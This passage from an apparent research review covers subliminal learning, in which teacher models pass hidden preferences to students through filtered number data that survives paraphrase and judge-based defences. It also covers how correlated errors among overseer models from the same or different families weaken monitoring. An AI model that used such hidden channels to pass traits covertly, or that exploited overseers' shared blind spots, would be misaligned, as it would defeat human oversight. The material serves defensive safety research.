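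The strength of the effect varies a lot between traits and between models. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3-VL 8B. Students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers about an animal they love, compared with 8% for the original model. Students of an owl-loving teacher named the owl as their favourite in only 9% of answers, while students of a crimson-loving teacher named crimson in 65%. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models.

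The usual control is a student trained on numbers that the same model generated without the hidden instruction, which shows that training on numbers does not by itself create the preference. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled a teacher's numbers across its answers. This sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the signal there depended mostly on the order and context of the numbers. Transfer generally failed when the student and teacher had different base models.

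### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues explained the dependence on the base model with a theorem. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights when it acquires the trait, and suppose the student still has the weights the teacher started from. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to a small change in each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, one step with learning rate η changes its weights by

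δ = η Jᵀ(JΔ)

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

δ · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A small enough step therefore moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, but never away. This holds for any input, including one unrelated to owls.

Suppose a teacher and a student each have two weights that start at 0, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights to 2 and 1. On some unrelated input, the output is the first weight minus the second, which is 1 for the teacher and 0 for the student. Training the student to match the teacher's output might raise its first weight by 0.1 and lower its second by 0.1. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the overlap between the two models' weight changes is still positive: 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

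Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small image classifier. They trained a teacher to recognize handwritten digits, then trained a student with the same initial weights only to match some extra outputs of the teacher on random noise. The student still recognized digits well above chance. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the inner layers, which feed both the digit outputs and the extra ones. In its experiments, transfer required shared initial weights.

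Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, notes that the theorem does not predict how much of a trait transfers. The theorem's condition is also sufficient but not necessary. Its argument does not apply to separately initialized networks, because the same weight plays different roles in each, but a trait could still transfer between them for some other reason.

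### A signal that depends on the network

Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the effect to a small set of divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. If an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher both continued the list "412, 709", they would agree at most positions, but at one position the first might write "315" and the second "662". When the researchers left such tokens out of the training loss, most of the transfer disappeared.

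The number "315" has no apparent connection to owls. It is informative only when compared with what the same network would have written without the trait, and that comparison requires the network's probabilities. An overseer that reads the list for meaning has the tokens but lacks those probabilities.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose how a preference gets into such choices. They found that a hidden instruction changes the teacher's activations in roughly the way a steering vector would. The vector makes the teacher favour owls, but it also slightly changes unrelated choices, such as which number comes next. Filtering removes the mentions of owls and leaves the unrelated changes. The student learns a similar vector because it helps predict the numbers, and so acquires the preference too. Removing the learned vector's effect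 from the student eliminated more than half of the trait-related behaviour, so the vector is an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

The unrelated changes differ between models. When Blank and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B or OLMo 3 7B with its own vector for a trait, the model became better at predicting numbers it had written while it had that trait. But OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This would explain why most attempts at transfer between base models had failed.

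### What the two models have to share

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested which properties two models must share for a trait to pass between them. They used small base models, mainly versions of Pythia (160 million parameters) and OLMo (1 billion) that differ in initial weights, the order of the training data, or the training corpus. The teachers learned to favour an animal and then wrote number sequences, and the students trained on 10,000 of these sequences after filtering. The researchers measured transfer as how much more probability a student gave the animal than a matched control student did.

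The table shows how many students ended up with a higher probability for the animal than every control student. The gains are in percentage points and cover only those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
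| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different initial weights | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, so none of these properties is necessary. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 students exceeded every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 229. Sharing a model still makes a large difference. Most students whose teacher was a different model did not exceed every control, and those that did typically gained a few percentage points at most. Such a gain is not trivial, since the untrained 160M models gave these animals a probability of only 0.11% to 1.24%. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training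 that also made the students worse at modelling ordinary text. In OLMo, training hardly affected this ability.

It is unclear which shared property matters most. In Pythia, sharing the initial weights helped more than sharing the data order, but in OLMo, sharing the corpus helped more than sharing the initial weights. The Pythia results for different initial weights also depend on just two models, which the researchers trained themselves after discovering that the published models meant to differ in initial weights did not.

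The 2025 theorem still holds, but the failures to pass traits between different models no longer suggest that shared initial weights are necessary. Both sets of results can be right, because Tang and colleagues ran thousands of student models under many settings and most of their cross-model runs showed little transfer. Some of those runs may have succeeded because models trained on similar text pick up some of the same accidental associations.

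Some of the signal was also simpler than the 2025 experiments suggested. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the sequences with a random one, drawn in proportion to how often the teacher began its answers with that number. This removed any pattern in the order, but the new sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. An overseer could count how often each number appears without access to the teacher's probabilities, but it would need numbers from an unaltered copy of the teacher for comparison. Even then, an unusual count would not show which trait was responsible.

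### The role of the tokenizer and the training method

Tang and colleagues hardly varied the tokenizer. The Pythia models in the number experiments share a tokenizer, which is similar to OLMo's. A second set of experiments used on-policy distillation and included Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, whose vocabularies are almost identical. When two tokenizers differed, the loss covered only the token ids on which they agreed. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, but none of these pairs tests transfer between models with substantially different tokenizers.

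Traits can pass between models through ordinary text even without a shared tokenizer. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, 2026) selected existing answers that became more likely under OLMo 2 1B when it was instructed to be sycophantic or malicious. Training on these answers strengthened the targeted trait in other models too, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Llama and Qwen have different vocabularies, so at least one of them must have a different vocabulary from OLMo 2. But ordinary answers can contain faint hints of a trait that any model could pick up, while numbers probably can't.

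A good test with number data would be to have Llama teach Qwen. Llama writes "412" as one token and Qwen writes it as three, so a preference that affects one choice in Llama would have to affect a series of choices in Qwen. Researchers would need two students that differ only in their tokenizers to isolate the tokenizer's effect.

Transfer also depends on the training method. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Blank and colleagues found transfer when they trained only the small set of weights that LoRA adds, but not when they trained all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that transfer is usually absent with full training, and that LoRA or a penalty on large changes can make it strong. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full training, but in a much smaller model, Pythia 160M. Developers who fine-tune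 with LoRA may therefore be more exposed than those who train every weight.

### From numbers to pictures

Amjith and colleagues showed in November 2026 that a preference learned from numbers can affect generated images. The image generator Qwen-Image interprets prompts using activations from Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images. The researchers replaced the original Qwen3-VL with students trained only on numbers. With a student whose teacher preferred cats, the share of images showing a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." Preferences for colours and art styles hardly affected the images.

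The training data and the resulting behaviour therefore don't have to be in the same medium. The experiment adds little evidence about what two models must share, because every teacher and student came from the same base model. The generator was already designed to read that model's activations, so it was not a separate student.

The study also shows that a student may pick up a topic from its teacher without picking up the teacher's attitude towards it. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher. The teacher's attitude did make a difference for owls and crimson.

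### Checking the text with another model

A filter that looks for mentions of a trait cannot catch a signal that contains no such mentions. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model, Qwen2.5 7B, write data for eight tasks, including lists of names, mathematical reasoning and news summaries. They removed references to the teacher's favourite animal with fixed rules, then with GPT-4.1 as a judge. Preferences still transferred in all eight tasks, though not for every animal. The news summaries passed on a preference for whales almost every time but no preference for giraffes.

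Rewriting the data may not help either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned training data whose effect survived 11 data-level defences, including having another model paraphrase every sample. The poisoning worked regardless of which model wrote the data and which trained on it.

Checking the trained student for one suspected trait can also fail. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared the gains for 30 related traits at a time, such as 30 colours. In 75.3% of cases, another trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability for "green" more than for "emerald".

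In on-policy distillation, text filters have even less evidence to examine, because the signal is in the teacher's probabilities rather than the student's text. An overseer with access to the logits is more likely to detect it. In Tang and colleagues' tests, tokens related to the teacher's favourite animal were among the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as they were among the original model's. Removing 43 animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer, and almost eliminated transfer from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M.

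But blocking a single token is not enough to stop the transfer. Madl removed the name of a company or product from the loss, and the student's probability for it still rose to an average of 0.40. The preference passed through tokens whose vectors are similar to the name's in the matrix that produces the logits.

### Using the teacher's base model as a detector

Hu and colleagues developed a more promising method, SALVE, which searches for the hidden instruction that best explains a dataset. If x is a question, y the teacher's answer and s a possible instruction, the method looks for the s that minimizes

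L(s) = −average of log P(y | x, s)

where P comes from the original base model. In theory, the teacher's actual instruction gives the lowest value if the data are unfiltered and plentiful. For number sequences written by Qwen2.5 7B with a favourite animal, the average loss was 0.523 without an instruction and 0.410 with the true one.

SALVE cannot try every possible instruction, so it first uses gradients to find a set of input vectors that lowers the loss. It then prompts the model to describe these vectors in words and keeps the sentences that explain the data best. The resulting instruction named the correct animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4-mini, which proposed instructions based on examples and the scores of its earlier attempts, did not name the animal in any run.

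This suggests that access to the base model's weights helps, but the comparison changed the model, the access and the search method all at once. Access alone was not enough, since six other methods that used the base model's gradients also failed in all 20 runs. Researchers could separate these factors by running SALVE on Qwen's numbers with a Llama model's weights, and then with those of another Qwen model.

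SALVE did work across models on the preference data that OLMo 2 1B had selected. For almost all of the five models Hu and colleagues tried, at least one of three runs produced an instruction that clearly described the trait. But this data also affected the other models' behaviour, so the result does not show that an unrelated model can detect a signal that doesn't affect it. Simpler scores based on log probabilities may also help. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that such a score partly detects stories and code that pass on social biases.

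Another approach examines how training changes the student's weights rather than examining the text. Egan and colleagues trained copies of one base model on different datasets from the same teacher, then looked for a change common to all of them. Each task requires different skills, but a trait of the teacher should change the weights in much the same way every time. When they greatly amplified the common change, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the change suppressed the preference with little effect on task performance. The method doesn't require a guess about the trait, but it needs several training runs. The researchers tested it only on animal preferences in one model trained with LoRA.

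Researchers have mostly tested these methods on simple traits that they planted on purpose. Madl also tested a tendency to agree with users' false statements, which four kinds of audit failed to detect in two model families. In a small classifier, the direction of the student's first training step predicted transfer well, but no check before training was reliable for any trait in a language model.

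A trial run can also give false reassurance. Pythia 160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them, so a test on one student could miss a trait that another would acquire. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 students showed almost no effect until the researchers added 16 random tokens to the students' system prompt. A developer should therefore record which model wrote each dataset and avoid training a student on data from a suspect teacher, even one from another model family.

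## Overseers from the same model family and from a different one

An overseer from the same family as the model it oversees can often use that model's token ids, probabilities or activations without converting them. But it may share the model's mistakes, and perhaps any hidden traits that passed between them in training. An overseer from another family usually has only text to work with. Developers accept this limit because they expect a model with different training to make different mistakes. Several studies have tested this, and the benefit is often smaller than developers might hope.

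### Agreement beyond chance

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. Two models with 50% accuracy and unrelated mistakes agree only half the time. The agreement rate alone therefore makes accurate models look more alike than they are.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

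κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models pick the same answer, and c_exp is what that probability would be for independent models of the same accuracy. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would. Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions. Independent models would both pick the correct option with probability 0.64 and the same wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.013, so c_exp is about 0.65. If the two models agree 75% of the time, κ is about 0.28.

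CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike some older measures. This suits oversight, because a mistake goes unnoticed only if the overseer makes the same one. CAPA also compares answer options instead of tokens, so the models can have different tokenizers.

Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

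Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected from random choices. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options or errors in the answer key, which would affect unrelated models too.

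Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on the first. Related models make more of the same mistakes, but unrelated models also share many. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will differ. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

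### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues also tested whether similarity affects a judge's verdicts. Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

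This can happen without favouritism. A judge that has no answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it will approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues reproduced the effect by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This inflated the scores of most models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same developer. It also lowered the scores of models more accurate than the judge, because they got no credit for correct answers to questions that the judge had got wrong. This second error is a problem when a weaker model oversees a stronger one.

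Judges may also respond to style or apparent authorship. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes earlier work that traced models' preference for their own text to familiarity, since they score predictable text more highly. The paper distinguishes this from a bias in which a model judges the same action differently when the context implies that the model took it. An operator may be able to reduce the second bias by presenting the work in a fresh conversation, without switching to another model family.

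A judge does not always do better with text from its own model family. In a control experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen judge scored 0.605 when assessing accounts written by a smaller Qwen model, while a DeepSeek judge scored 0.615.

### Learning from a dissimilar supervisor

Differences between models can also be useful in training. In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels examples and a larger one learns from the labels. Only the text and the labels pass between the models, so they don't need the same tokenizer.

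Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and had already trained on the task, while the students had 7 to 9 billion. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisors' 79.2%. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors, and the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. It weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy, which suggests that the supervisors' lead in accuracy explains much of the original correlation.

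They trained another copy of each student on the correct labels to find out where the gain came from. On test questions that this copy got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time, apparently by using knowledge it already had. On questions that the copy got wrong and the supervisor got right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the supervisor passed on, although some of those answers could have been lucky guesses. All these results are correlations, and the researchers note that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

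### When both overseers accept a false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the case that matters most for oversight, in which two models accept the same false claim and nothing alerts the operator. They call this false agreement. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

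FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the effect of correlation. Suppose one overseer accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. The table also shows how many of the better overseer's errors an operator would find by checking every disagreement.

| Correlation | False claims both accept | Better overseer's errors exposed |
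|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

False agreement cannot exceed 5%, because the better overseer accepts at most 5% of false claims. The two overseers have different error rates, so the correlation between their errors cannot reach 1.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, covering simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers asked each model whether each claim was true and recorded the probability that it would answer "Yes". They also trained two linear probes on each model's final-layer activations. One used the difference between the mean activations for true and false claims,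 and the other was a logistic classifier.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference probes: error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mean-difference probes: false agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probes: error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic probes: false agreement | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation with both logistic and mean-difference probes, but it hardly changed false agreement. Part of the reason is that OLMo and GPT-J, with only one model each, could appear only in cross-family pairs and were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. With mean-difference probes, the gap was still 0.9 points, but it was not statistically reliable among models of similar size.

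The formula shows why lower correlation helped so little. In the three larger families, the correlation term for mean-difference probes fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, while the independence term rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which models are paired matters far more than whether they come from the same family.

These probes made errors on roughly a fifth of claims. When overseers are more accurate, lowering the correlation between their errors prevents a larger share of the errors they make together. If both overseers accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%, a reduction of about a sixth. If both accept only 1%, the same change lowers that share from 0.37% to 0.27%, a reduction of more than a quarter. Using overseers from different families could therefore help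 more when both are very accurate, provided that it still lowers the correlation. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this becomes harder as models improve.

### Reading activations improves accuracy

An overseer with access to activations may be more accurate than one that uses only the model's answers. Text answers led to false agreement on 30.2% of false claims, largely because the models answered "Yes" too readily. Gorbett and colleagues therefore raised the threshold for text answers until both methods, text answers and probes, accepted the same number of claims. The table splits the remaining false agreement into the two terms of the formula.

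| | Independence term | Correlation term | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mean-difference probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Almost all the improvement comes from the probes' lower error rates. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers (0.28 against 0.25). The comparison also favours the probes because they were trained on labelled claims, and the models that gave the text answers were not. This fairly reflects how an operator would use them, but it does not show that activations are inherently more reliable than text.

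Activations sometimes contain information that the answer lacks. On common misconceptions, the models were wrong about 39% of the claims in the half they were most confident about. For every model, both probes separated true from false claims in that half better than the model's own confidence did. The probes' advantage was mostly small on film reviews and passage questions, where confident answers were usually right.

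### A minimum that needs no labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, and operators who need an overseer usually don't know this. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this problem by using pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims has made a mistake, so two models that each accept both share a mistake. An operator can detect this without knowing which claim is false. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because false agreement must be at least that high.

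| First model accepts | Second model accepts | Shared error? | Counted in the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | Both claims | Yes | Yes |
| Both claims | Only "larger" | Yes | No |
| Only "larger" | Only "larger" | Yes | No |
| Only "smaller" | Only "smaller" | No | No |

The last two rows look the same to someone who doesn't know the correct answer, because in both cases each model accepts one claim and rejects the other, and the two models agree. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the unlabelled verdicts can separate these cases without further assumptions.

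The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on how the overseer makes its errors. For text answers at their normal threshold, the share was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, because models that overuse "Yes" contradict themselves. It was 30% to 78% with the stricter threshold, and 5% to 77% for probes trained on both claims of each pair. Training an overseer to be consistent can lower the floor without removing the shared errors, so a floor near zero is not evidence that two overseers are safe to combine.

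The floor can miss many shared errors. On three of the datasets, again with the stricter threshold, 8% to 37% of the pairs on which two models' text answers accepted a common claim involved a shared error, while the floor was only 2% to 11%. The floor also depends on well-formed pairs, because if both claims in a pair are true, two models that correctly accept them will count as sharing an error.

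### Checking another model's work

In Gorbett and colleagues' study, the models judged fixed claims and never saw each other's answers, so neither model in a pair oversaw the other. The family comparison used only probes. The study therefore doesn't measure how well a text-only overseer from another family checks answers that the overseen model wrote, which someone choosing such an overseer needs to know.

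Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this on nine datasets, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. One model solved a problem, and another read the answer and judged whether it was correct. They measured the benefit as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and an overseer accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are then correct, a gain of 22 points. If the overseer accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 9 points.

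Gains were largest when the overseer came from another family, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from others. Even between families, the more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the overseer accepted and the less it helped.

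These results make a stronger case for using an overseer from a different family than Gorbett and colleagues' do. One possible reason is that a written solution, unlike a fixed claim, contains reasoning that a related model may be more likely to accept. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of family from that of solver strength. A strong overseer's relatives are often strong solvers too, which leaves less room for improvement, while the other families include weaker models whose mistakes may be easier to find. A fairer test would match solvers from the same and different families by accuracy.

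The study also provides little evidence about tokenizers. Lu and colleagues count the base and fine-tuned versions of a model as separate families, even though developers often keep the same tokenizer when they fine-tune a model. A base Llama 3 model that checks a fine-tuned one therefore counts as a cross-family overseer.

### Has anyone varied only the tokenizer?

Models from different families usually differ in training data, architecture and fine-tuning as well as tokenizer. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers have to train models that are otherwise the same. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) did this with 14 existing tokenizers. Their models have about 1 billion parameters and share an architecture and a mixture of training data. Tokens that appear in more than one vocabulary start with the same vector in each model. Each model was trained on the same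 number of tokens, so those with longer tokens were trained on more text.

The researchers asked easy questions and then altered the text, for example with typing errors or decorative Unicode letters. The decorative letters reduced accuracy by 51% to 61% with 13 of the tokenizers, but by only 11% with the XGLM model's tokenizer, which first converts such letters to plain ones. A tokenizer can protect a model from a particular kind of disguised text. But two overseers with the tokenizers of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 would both be vulnerable to decorative letters, despite their different vocabularies. These averages do not show whether the models failed on the same questions.

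In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained further models that differ in their tokenizers. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 25 pairs of tokenizers that differ in one setting. Both papers measure how well the models predict text, and *TokEval* also tests language, mathematics and programming skills.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, reanalysed 49 models from TokSuite and TokEval on multiple-choice questions. They separated the probability that a model gives one of the listed answers from the probability that it picks the correct one among them. Two models that give the listed answers total probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 will choose the same option if each puts 80% of its total on the correct answer. Changing the tokenizer mostly affected the total, which does not affect accuracy. This hints that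 tokenizers may have a limited effect on which answer a model chooses on ordinary text. However, two models with the same accuracy can still make different mistakes.

No published experiment appears to have varied the tokenizer alone and measured whether overseers make the same errors. Leong's safety classifiers, discussed earlier, differed in too many other ways to settle the question. Researchers could start with the TokSuite models, train each one as a classifier on the same labelled claims, and calculate the error correlation for every pair. They would also need pairs with the same tokenizer but different random starting weights, to see how much the errors differ for other reasons.

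### Choosing an overseer

Adding overseers from more families is an expensive way to get a little more independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

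independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18. The correlation was about 0.44 for the two same-family pairs and averaged 0.39 for the others, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered n to 1.93. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the errors are reasonable readings that most people did not share. But the correlation was just as high in a test that asked which of two responses was better.

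Choosing the two models with the least correlated errors does not work well either. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, this rule produced 12.8% false agreement on passage questions, compared with 6.3% for the best pair. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of independence. An operator should therefore measure each candidate's accuracy and the errors it shares with the overseen model, using labelled examples that resemble the real task.

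The remaining shared errors are more common among claims that the overseers accept with little confidence. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the accepted claims by the less confident probe's distance from its threshold. In the 10% closest to the threshold, 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% of all accepted claims. This ranking needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. A detector trained on labelled false agreements from other datasets did worse.

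An operator with access to the overseen model's activations can also combine the two kinds of overseer by running a probe on the activations and sending uncertain cases to a text-only overseer from another family. Google's misuse probes for Gemini gave better results when a Gemini model that read the text decided the uncertain cases. It is not known whether a text-only overseer from another family would do even better. Gorbett and colleagues paired probes only with probes and text answers only with text answers, so their results do not show how often a probe and a text-only overseer from another family would miss the same cases.
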